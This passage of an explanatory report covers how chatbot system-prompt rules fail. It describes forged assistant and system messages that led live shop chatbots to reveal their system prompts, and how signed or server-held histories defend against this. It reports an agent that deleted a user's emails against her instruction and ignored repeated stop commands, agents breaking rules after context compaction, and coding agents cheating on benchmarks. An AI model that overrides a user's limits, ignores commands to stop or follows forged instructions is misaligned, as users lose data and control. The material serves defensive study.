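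The shop is at risk if its website accepts the history from the customer's browser, and Kaya and colleagues found that many real websites do. They examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that website owners install, used on more than 10,000 sites. Eight, on about 8,000 sites, kept the history in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever the browser sent back. A visitor could forge assistant replies in all eight and system messages in seven of them.

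The researchers tested this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, and included contact details and a way for owners to opt out. Asking the chatbot for its system prompt worked on 1% of sites, compared with 56% for a forged system message and 55% for a forged assistant message. Since the shop keeps its staff code in the system prompt, either forgery could have exposed it. The owners would probably not have noticed, because none of the affected plugins showed the forged messages in their dashboards.

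Forged system messages are particularly hard to address through model training because models trained on the instruction hierarchy learn to put system messages first, and a model that has learned this well will also obey a forged one. Kaya and colleagues could not test forged system messages on Anthropic's and Google's models because the companies' interfaces accepted only one system message at the time. Anthropic now accepts mid-conversation system messages on some models, so a plugin that passed on labels from the browser could create the same weakness in those models.

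After the researchers reported the problem in October 2024, the maker of the most popular plugin moved the conversation history to its server within about two months. Another developer said some customers' workflows depended on being able to change messages, and added a warning in the logs instead.

### Keeping the record on the server

When the server stores the conversation history, the browser sends a new message and an identifier for the conversation. The server looks up the earlier messages, adds the new one with a user label and sends the whole sequence to the model. The user cannot submit an assistant reply. This is why Microsoft says ChatGPT and its own Copilot are not vulnerable to the Context Compliance Attack.

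Developers can choose between the two arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, developers manage the history in the company's older chat interface, while the newer one can continue from an earlier response's identifier or a stored conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state* shows that developers can also turn off storage in the newer interface and send the history themselves. They then receive the model's reasoning encrypted, but the visible messages are ordinary text.

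An attacker with an API account will choose the option that accepts a forged history. Offering server-held history therefore protects operators who use it against forgery by their customers, but it does not protect the provider against API users. To prevent forgery by API users, the provider would have to stop accepting histories from clients.

Russinovich and Salem also point out that storing every user's full history would be expensive. By default, OpenAI deletes stored responses after 30 days unless they belong to a stored conversation. Anthropic's beta threads expire five minutes after the last request, so an application whose customers take longer to reply still needs its own copy.

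A record on the server is also unreliable if untrusted sources can write to it. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) reports that apps connected to ChatGPT could add text to the context they share with other apps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) notes that a user who cannot change the history can still type a fake one inside a normal message. The role probes suggest that this might work, since assistant-style text kept its high Assistantness under a user label. However, Ye and colleagues did not test whether models act on imitated replies.

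### Signed histories

Microsoft's other suggestion lets the client keep the history but lets the provider detect changes to it. The provider uses a secret key, k, to compute a short code from the conversation. Microsoft does not give a detailed design, but a simple version would work as follows.

1. The model writes reply rₜ to message qₜ. The server adds both to the earlier history, giving Hₜ.
2. The server computes a signature, σₜ = Sign(k, c, t, s, Hₜ), where c identifies the conversation, t is the number of the turn and s is the system prompt.
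3. The server sends the reply and the signature to the client and doesn't need to keep either.
4. When the user writes again, the client sends back the history, the signature and the new message.
5. The server checks the signature against the history. If a single character has changed, the check fails and the server rejects the request. Otherwise, the model answers and the server signs the longer history.

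The new message doesn't need a signature, because the user can write anything in it. The server only has to label it as a user message.

Giovanny and colleagues tested a related check on stored history. It caught all 126 changes for each model with no false alarms. The mathematics nearly guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked. The check did not address instructions in the current message. Other defences in the same study looked for the typical format of an override and stopped those that had it. Overrides rephrased without that format succeeded 48% to 50% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

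The signature has to cover the whole conversation. If the server signed messages one by one, an attacker could delete a refusal or copy a genuine reply from another chat, and every remaining signature would still be valid.

Even a signature on the whole conversation history does not show that the history is the latest version. An attacker who gets a refusal at turn 6 can go back to the signed history from turn 5 and try something else. *ElephantAgent* (2026), which describes a system for protecting AI agents' stored memory, lists the reuse of an older sealed history as a separate attack, and *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) does the same for prompts and context reused across sessions. To prevent this, the server would have to remember each conversation's latest turn number. That takes far less storage than the full text, but the interface would no longer be stateless, and users could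 no longer edit and resend a message.

A signature also doesn't show whether the assistant should have given a reply. If a customer persuades the assistant to accept an amendment, the server signs the acceptance like any other reply. Signing the history therefore stops attackers from forging the model's consent, but it doesn't stop Skeleton Key, which relies on the model actually consenting.

No major provider appears to sign visible replies in this way, and Anthropic's signatures cover only the model's reasoning. A provider could detect forgeries and still allow synthetic examples by marking unsigned replies as written by the developer. The model would then have to learn to give those replies less weight, which is again the problem of getting models to respect labels.

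### Open-weight models

Neither remedy restricts a person who downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own computer, because that person also runs the server. They can edit the stored history, switch off the signature check, or skip the chat software and write the token sequence directly, including the reserved markers.

Microsoft suggests that an open model's architecture could be changed to reject histories without a valid signature. Russinovich and Salem describe this as a more involved defence, and neither account explains how it would work. One difficulty is that a model running on the user's computer would need the signing key there to sign its new replies, so the user could sign forgeries with it too. If the provider signed the replies on its own server, the model could no longer run independently. The user could also modify the model to remove the check, since they have all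 of its weights.

This matters for the provider's safety rules but not for the shop's rule about the code. If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own server, the customer still has access only to the website. The shop can keep the history, control the labels and protect the markers just as it could with a commercial model.

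## How a long conversation weakens the system prompt

Instruction drift is the weakening of a rule during a long conversation, even though the rule is still in the context. An attacker relies on it when they chat with a shop's assistant about shoes for an hour before asking for the discount code it was told to withhold. Drift can also happen in long conversations with honest customers.

The effect of length is hard to isolate because a longer conversation usually also contains more text that conflicts with the system prompt and more of the model's own earlier replies. Most experiments change several of these things at once.

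### Two chatbots talking for eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user. The other was under test and might be instructed, for example, to reply only in French.

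To check a given round, the researchers went back to it and replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what a tourist should do in London. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French when the system prompt required French. The full set had 100 system prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

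Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow the instruction given to the copy simulating the user, which it had never seen but had apparently picked up from that copy's messages. The researchers repeated the test with no system prompt for the simulated user and concluded that the competing instruction did not explain the drift.

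Li and colleagues suspected that the attention mechanism was the cause. When a model computes the next token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers added up the weights on the system prompt in 12 conversations with the smaller Llama 2 7B. The total stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly over a growing text, the total would have fallen smoothly during the replies too. Their mathematical explanation, for a simplified model, is that the model's own tokens stay in the same narrow region of its internal space as the system prompt, while the user's messages bring in tokens from outside it.

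This evidence is suggestive, but the attention data came from one head in a smaller model than the one that showed the drift. Li and colleagues describe the two effects as occurring together but treat the causal link as a hypothesis.

### Split-softmax

If the system prompt gets too little attention, giving it more should help. Split-softmax does this while the model is running, without any retraining. Let π be the share of attention on the system prompt and αᵢ the weight on token i. The method raises π to a power k between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1:

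- for tokens in the system prompt, αᵢ′ = αᵢ · πᵏ / π
- for all other tokens, αᵢ′ = αᵢ · (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

At k = 1, the attention shares stay the same. If the system prompt has 10% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to about 32%, and the share of everything else falls from 90% to 68%.

Too strong a correction makes the model worse at other tasks, so the researchers compared methods at settings that lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by the same amount. They compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. In 16-turn conversations, guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Split-softmax did better than repetition in the early turns and worse in the later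 ones.

The test used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings. It shows that extra attention strengthens a system prompt, which would be true even if something other than lost attention caused the drift. The shop also couldn't use split-softmax through a commercial API, because the method requires changing the computation inside the model.

### Measuring each role's influence

Attention weights describe a step inside the model, and a token with a small weight can still have a large effect on the reply. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, measure the effect on the output instead. They remove all the text of one role from the prompt and see how much the probabilities of the next token change. The influence of role R is

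I(R) = JSD( P(· | full prompt) ‖ P(· | prompt without R) )

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. To calculate it for distributions P and Q, take their average, M = ½(P + Q), and then

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/M(x))

The result ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), when they don't overlap. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

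Two outcomes are enough to show the calculation, although a real model's distribution covers its whole vocabulary. Suppose the shop's assistant keeps its rule with probability 0.3 given the full prompt, 0.2 without the system prompt, and 0.9 without the customer's messages.

- For the system prompt, P is (0.3, 0.7), Q is (0.2, 0.8) and M is (0.25, 0.75). The two sums are about 0.0064 and 0.0070, so I(system) is about 0.007 nats.
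- For the customer's messages, Q is (0.9, 0.1) and M is (0.6, 0.4). The two sums are about 0.184 and 0.226, so I(user) is about 0.205 nats.

The customer's messages have about 30 times as much influence as the system prompt. Liu and colleagues use the term "role-influence inversion" for cases where a lower-ranked role has more influence than a higher-ranked one.

An inversion doesn't prove that the model has broken a rule. The score measures how far a role moves the output but not in which direction, so messages that made the assistant more careful would count too. A user's question also has a large effect on the answer. In the researchers' multi-turn tests, the system prompt had no more influence than the user on average, even when the model followed the system prompt. Their detector activated 77.7% of the time in multi-turn conversations where the instructions did not conflict.

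In the first of two further experiments on possible causes, Liu and colleagues moved the system prompt to the end of the context, right before the reply. The lower-ranked roles still had more influence when the model failed, so the recency of the user's messages is not the only cause, although Liu and colleagues blame recency elsewhere in the paper.

In the second, they changed the assistant's earlier replies, which had reinforced the format the user wanted. Replacing those replies with neutral filler made the model follow the system prompt more often, and replacing them with replies written as if the user had never contradicted the system prompt helped even more. Part of the weakening therefore comes from the model copying its own earlier behaviour. This makes it more plausible that the model's acknowledgement in Skeleton Key has an effect of its own.

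### Correcting the output

IHDec also uses the influence scores to correct the model while it writes. If the user outweighs the system prompt, the method computes an adjustment for every possible next token:

Δ = ln P(· | prompt without user) − ln P(· | prompt without system)

It then scales the set of adjustments to length 1, multiplies it by a strength β, and adds it to the scores that the model converts into probabilities. In the shop example, the adjustment is ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, for keeping the rule and ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, for breaking it. Scaling turns these into 0.59 and −0.81. With β = 1, the probability of keeping the rule rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

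The researchers set β to 1,300 in their main tests. The effect on a typical token is much smaller than that number suggests, because scaling spreads a total length of 1 over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. They also reduced the strength by 3% with each new token to keep the reply on topic. After 100 tokens, about 5% of it is left, so the method would do little to stop a discount code from appearing near the end of a long answer.

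The main test used IHEval, a benchmark in which users contradict formatting rules in the system prompt. The table shows average scores for following the system prompt when instructions conflicted. ISE and VerIH are training methods.

| Model | Method | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ISE | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IHDec | 52.1% | 50.7% |
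| Qwen3-8B | None | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | VerIH | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | IHDec | 43.8% | 41.9% |

Liu and colleagues argue that models have more trouble with conflicting instructions in multi-turn conversations. This is true of Llama with ISE, but Llama without it scored twice as high in multi-turn conversations as in single-turn ones. Some multi-turn cases may have been easier because they had a contradiction only in an earlier message, which could explain the higher score. Comparing the single-turn and multi-turn scores therefore does not isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

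The paper also claims that IHDec outperforms training-based methods in multi-turn conflicts. IHDec outperformed ISE on Llama, but it scored almost ten points lower than VerIH on Qwen3-8B. Adding IHDec to VerIH left the multi-turn score almost unchanged at 51.5%.

The correction also has drawbacks. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average score when instructions did not conflict from 85.2% to 80.4%. Generating each token took roughly twice as long on most of the models the researchers timed. The method also needs access to token probabilities and masked runs of the model, so it works only with open-weight models. Larger models gained more from it, but even Qwen3-32B reached only 38.5% on the researchers' overall measure, up from 12.7%.

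In a smaller test that is closer to the shop's problem, a user told the model some test scores, asked it to keep them secret, and later requested a report that would naturally include them. Llama 3.1 8B protected such information in 80.1% of cases without IHDec and 86.3% with it. Both instructions came from the user, so the test doesn't show how well the model would protect an operator's secret.

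### Position, role and label

Unlike a user message, a system prompt comes first, has the system role, and often contains text identifying it as the operator's policy. If a model ignores the system prompt, any of these differences could be the reason. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built a benchmark called WhoWins to separate their effects.

The benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. For example, the operator's line might ask for field names in one style of capitalisation and the user's line for another. A program can then tell which line the model followed. The wording stays the same while the delivery changes:

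- To test position, the researchers put the operator's line before or after the competing line.
- To test role, they sent it either in the real system message or as text inside a user message, with the same label naming it as the operator's policy.

The study tested 14 open-weight models from three families and scored 1,887,356 replies. For gpt-oss, the operator's instruction went in the developer message. The table gives the range across the models in each family, counting only replies that followed one of the competing instructions. The middle column covers conflicts among user messages, tool results and saved notes.

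| Family | Operator's line wins when sent first | Later line wins among other sources | Gain for the operator from going last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% | 69–89% | 20–48 points |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% | 60–81% | Not possible |
| gpt-oss | 63–76% | 51–58% | 12–20 points |

When later messages conflicted with an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation, models in both Qwen families usually followed the later messages. The gpt-oss models usually followed the operator's instruction when they acted, but they often took no action. Across all usable replies, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the operator's instruction 35% of the time and the larger one 51%, compared with about 30% for a Qwen 3.5 model similar in size to the larger one. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which may explain the difference. But the families also differ in chat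 format, and there are only two gpt-oss models.

The system prompt loses influence because other messages follow it, not because it comes first. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first took precedence 72% to 95% of the time, but this fell to 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages.

When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed the operator's instruction 6 to 49 percentage points less often if it was in the real system message than if it was labelled text in a user message. Laddha and colleagues point out that the position of the tool definitions may confound this result. Chat templates put those definitions in the system or developer message too, so the two versions also differed in where the instruction stood relative to them. No model showed this drop on formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

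On gpt-oss, the developer role helped by 19 to 26 points on tasks that involved refusing an action or putting steps in order. A rule against revealing a code is more like a refusal than a tool call, so putting it in the developer message would probably help the shop.

Most of these trials used one-line instructions. When the operator's line was sent first, gpt-oss followed it 15 to 30 percentage points less often if the researchers had placed the lines inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. The shop's system prompt would probably be at least that long. A keyword search found that fewer than 3% of the replies that took a side in a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged, so the shop would get little warning from the replies.

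Each trial in WhoWins is one short task, so it tests the order of messages rather than the length of a conversation. It shows that a later request can override an earlier rule almost immediately on some models. A customer talking to a Qwen-based assistant might therefore not need a long conversation to override its rules.

### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

The shop's rule is a prohibition. Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, but keep following rules that require an action.

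In this experiment, 12 models worked through a scripted investigation of a computer fault. At the second turn, each read a file with eight rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Between turn 5 and turn 25, depending on the trial, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked whether the model had followed all eight rules.

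Detailed results exist for four models. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but always included the incident number. Compliance with the ban fell from 60% to 10% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and fell and then partly recovered for NVIDIA's Nemotron. Google's Gemma 4 31B broke the ban in only two of 363 trials.

But most of the decline comes from this one rule. By turn 25, Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks had also fallen, from 100% to 53%, but the model still avoided the word "however" in every trial and the first person in 97%. Qwen 3.5 often failed to end its replies with a required marker, even at turn 5. The results therefore show only that some prohibitions fade on some models.

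The model may instead be copying its earlier replies, which would explain the results at least as well. Each reply that contains the incident number gives the model another example to copy. A reply without bullet points gives it no such example, but a reply that breaks the rule gives it bullet points to copy. Gamage acknowledges this possibility and proposes testing models at late turns with an artificial history in which every reply follows the instructions. Liu and colleagues' experiment with altered replies suggests that the history would make a difference.

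Gamage also tested whether irrelevant material speeds up the decline by adding 20 tool definitions, about 10,000 tokens. At turn 5, this reduced Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50%. By turn 25, compliance was 20% with or without the definitions. On two other models, Gamage compared the definitions with neutral text of similar length. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the extra failures on Gemini 2.5 Flash and none on Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the added text seems to matter as well as its length.

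Some commercial models showed little or no steady decline. Without the added definitions, Claude Sonnet 4 broke at least one rule in 16% of trials at turn 5 and 27% at turn 25. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 10% and 3%, with no clear trend in between.

None of this evidence directly tests a rule about keeping a secret. All eight rules concerned formatting or style, and the models read them in a file rather than in the system prompt. Gamage says the immediate next step is to test rules such as never revealing a password.

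### Drift from the assistant persona

A model's general character can also drift, even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal activity as it played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They then subtracted the average for these characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

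The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant persona. They drifted much further when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, not on the length of the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Earlier turns may still have had an indirect effect, because each message also depends on the conversation before it.

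Drift was moderately associated with harm. When Lu and colleagues followed a role-playing turn with a harmful question, the correlation between distance from the assistant persona and harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. To limit the drift, they used a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis. If the position falls below a minimum, τ, the method raises it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

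This research applies more to a provider's safety training than to the shop's rule, since a model can act as a normal assistant and still give away a code. Questions about shoes and returns also resemble the practical requests that kept models in character. For rules learned in safety training, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* reports that a model's internal signal of harm became clearer during an attack but was only weakly connected to refusal.

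OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The statement did not address operators' instructions.

### Does repeating the rules help?

The simplest remedy is for the application to repeat the rules during the conversation. Li and colleagues found that this worked best in the later rounds, when drift was greatest. Laddha and colleagues' results also support this, since models followed an operator's instruction more often when it came after the competing instruction than before it. In these conflicts, gpt-oss followed a developer message sent last 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for the same text in a user message, so a late reminder should be sent in an actual developer message. Moving the instruction to the end also helped on Qwen 3, but the model followed it in most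 conflicts in only three of ten configurations.

These experiments differ from what the shop would do. Li and colleagues used a model from 2023, and Laddha and colleagues moved a single line instead of repeating it. Gamage recommends repeating the rules about every seven turns on Qwen 3.5 and every ten on Mistral, roughly when compliance with the ban on bullet points falls to 50%. Gamage says this restores compliance, but the experiment never repeated the rules. For a rule that protects a secret, waiting until half of the replies break it would also be far too late.

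Telling the model once that system instructions outrank the user's is less dependable. Liu and colleagues put such a statement at the start of the system prompt. On Qwen3-8B, the score in single-turn conflicts rose from 27.7% to 48.9%, but the score in multi-turn conflicts rose only from 25.8% to 27.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the multi-turn score fell from 31.2% to 13.3%. Llama also followed instructions less well when there was no conflict, so the extra text may have interfered with following instructions in general.

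Numbered priorities worked better in WhoWins, especially when the model reasoned before answering. Among replies that followed one of the two lines, the largest Qwen 3.5 model obeyed the higher-priority line 95% of the time with reasoning on, up from 76% with reasoning off. But when the researchers included replies that followed neither line, no model respected even two levels of priority 95% of the time.

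The shop could have its server add a short reminder after each customer message, using a system or developer role if the model accepts one there. The reminder should repeat the rule but not the code, because that would put the code right before the reply. Reminders also use up context, so if they are long, the application has to cut or summarise old text sooner. No one has yet measured how often a current model needs reminding to protect a secret.

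## Rules deleted by truncation and summarising

Deletion removes a rule from the model's input entirely. It can happen when a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in, and the application truncates (cuts) old text or compacts it into a summary.

### Truncation

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on a model with an 8,000-token window. The system prompt uses 500 tokens, and each exchange (a customer message and a reply) uses 400. After 18 exchanges, the conversation is 500 + 18 × 400 = 7,700 tokens long. The nineteenth would bring it to 8,100, so the application has to remove something.

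The simplest program deletes the oldest message first, which is the system prompt. The remaining 7,600 tokens fit in the context window, but the model answers the nineteenth message without the shop's rule. The code and every other instruction, such as a limit on refunds, may be gone too.

A better program pins the system prompt, meaning it never deletes the prompt, and instead removes the oldest exchange whenever it needs room for a new one. The shop's rule stays throughout the conversation, but the model no longer sees what the customer said at the start.

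Developers can choose between several kinds of truncation. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Assistants interface has one setting that keeps only the latest messages and another that drops messages from the middle. The choice strongly affects whether rules stated early in the conversation are followed. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The agents broke an early rule in 38% of trials when the program kept only recent text, and in none when it also kept the oldest turn. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only recent messages, the agent lost the rule and broke it in all 20 trials.

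Larger windows delay the problem. With a million tokens, the same customer chat wouldn't overflow until the 2,499th exchange. But a customer can fill the window sooner by pasting in long documents, and an agent that reads files or emails can fill a large window after a single request.

### Compaction step by step

Most agents now summarise old text. The details vary, but the usual procedure has four steps.

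1. The application counts the tokens in the history, H. It starts compaction when the length of H reaches αL, where L is the context window and α is a fraction set by the developer. With a 128,000-token window and α = 0.8, this happens at 102,400 tokens. Many agents wait until the window is 90% to 95% full.
2. The application sends the history to a language model, often the one already in use, and asks for a summary that will allow the work to continue.
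3. The model writes the summary. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, models reduced 100,000 tokens to between about 350 and 860. Summaries of 10,000 tokens were nearly as long, so a rule in a long conversation has to compete with much more material for the same space.
4. The summary replaces the history. The next request contains the system prompt, the summary and the new message.

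The application may keep the full transcript in storage, but the model no longer reads it. Summarising the full transcript again for every question would be too slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that, for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, this would cost $13 per question with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. The next compaction therefore works from the previous summary and whatever came after it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

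### Why a user's rule is more exposed

An agent normally puts the system prompt at the start of every request, so a bad summary can't remove it. A rule that a user states once is only in the history. Chen delivered the same rule in different ways and then compacted the conversation. Violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the application preserved. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a saved memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

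The shop's rule is therefore safe from compaction as long as it stays in the system prompt. It would be at risk if the assistant had to look it up in a policy document during the chat. Some products reload such material after compaction. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically restores most of the content loaded at startup.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the same setup had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. She told it several times from her phone to stop, then ran to the computer it was on. Fortune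 (2026) also covered the incident.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had previously deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed some. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on despite her messages telling it to stop, since those were new.

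Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. They let the agent work until its context reached 100,000 tokens, compacted the context, and told the agent to continue without giving it permission to delete anything. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary left out the user's instruction.

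The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in about 37% of those sessions and in 8% of the 25 that had it. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different prompts. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of them, it wrote its own statement of approval before deleting the emails.

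### How often summaries lose a rule

Wang and colleagues also measured losses on a larger scale. They added one of 15 instructions, such as never writing the user's phone number into a file, to the first user message of 50 long conversations. This gave 750 cases per condition for each kind of conversation. After compaction, another model judged whether the instruction was still in the text. Its judgments matched a human's in all 50 cases the researchers checked.

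The table shows how often the instruction survived. The general prompt, from Anthropic's documentation, is a request for anything that would help the model continue the task. The structured prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section for the user's constraints and preferences. GPT-5.4-mini summarised longer conversations of about 220,000 tokens, with up to 300 cases per condition.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
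|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average across the study's methods was 17%, with a range from 0% to 98%. A section for constraints helped in the tool-use and research conversations but not in chat, the setting closest to the shop's. However, the researchers built each long chat by joining about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction from the first could easily look like part of a finished topic. A customer's chat about a single order would be more coherent, so the summary might keep more of it.

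Whether a rule survives also depends on where and how the user states it. With gpt-oss-120b and the structured prompt, a rule in a tool-use conversation survived 36% of the time when it was in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. Calling a rule important helped somewhat. Repeating it helped too, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions.

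These instructions had already lost much of their effect before anything was deleted. Wang and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b questions with two possible answers, one of which complied with the instruction. The model chose the compliant answer 59% to 71% of the time with the whole conversation in place, and 46% to 51% of the time when the conversation had never contained the instruction. When the instruction came after a summary, right before the question, compliance was at least 93%.

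Chen's experiment separates deletion from this fading more clearly because its conversations were shorter. Chen tested agents built on seven models on nine tasks. Each task included a rule early on and a later request to break it, and a program checked whether the agent's action broke the rule. Across 1,323 trials, including the tests of attacks and defences, no agent broke a rule that was still in the full conversation. After one compaction, the agents broke the rule in 30% of trials. The rate varied by model, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

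Chen then tested the cause directly by editing a summary. A GLM-5.1 agent broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. Three agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of trials when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, but the GLM-5.1 agent broke it in 53% when DeepSeek wrote them. An operator who tests only the model that talks to customers could therefore miss the problem if another model writes the summaries.

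Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the 30% figure may not apply to every product. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit on the summary fell from 300 words to 15. Chen also argues that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, since DeepSeek broke rules in 59% of trials after compaction and 37% with no rule. But those rates are 16 and 10 out of 27 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. Across all seven models, the rate without a rule was higher, at 47%.

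### Which rules disappear

Summaries meant to help a model continue its task tend to keep what it needs for the next step and lose restrictions on how to take that step. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied this in coding agents in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).

In the first experiment, agents compacted their context at different frequencies during long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored nearly the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse on the paper-reproduction task when it compacted frequently, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60.

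Rules could be lost even when scores stayed stable. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, and the first user message prohibited copying the original, basing their work on it or using the internet. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of these three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

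The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a feature from the files it has already written, but those files may not show what the user told it to leave alone.

Overall, 81% of the instructions in these sessions survived, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models. Many of the real instructions also described the work itself, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted general instructions that often had little to do with the surrounding conversation.

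None of this shows that losing a rule made the coding agents cheat. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the agents began cheating before the first compaction. An agent that was already breaking a rule might also have been less likely to include that rule in a summary.

Chen also found that compaction increased violations of a company's own policies, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, by an average of 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway. For example, no agent disclosed a customer's social security number after losing the rule against it. A discount code is much less obviously sensitive, so the shop probably couldn't rely on the model's general caution if the rule were deleted.

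### Repeated compaction

If a rule has a 0.9 chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the other compactions, its chance of surviving k of them is 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten. A summariser that seems reliable in a single test can therefore lose many rules over a long session. In Chen's test, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds of compaction.

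A constant survival rate is only an approximation. In Salle and colleagues' study, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules and the tenth about 36%. If each compaction had kept 69% of the remaining rules, fewer than 3% of the original rules would have been left after ten.

A rule that gets into the first summary may be easier to keep, because it appears in a short text instead of a long history. The average also mixes models that compact at different rates. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often when the threshold was low and also dropped the most rules, so it may affect the later averages more than the earlier ones.

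### Accident and attack

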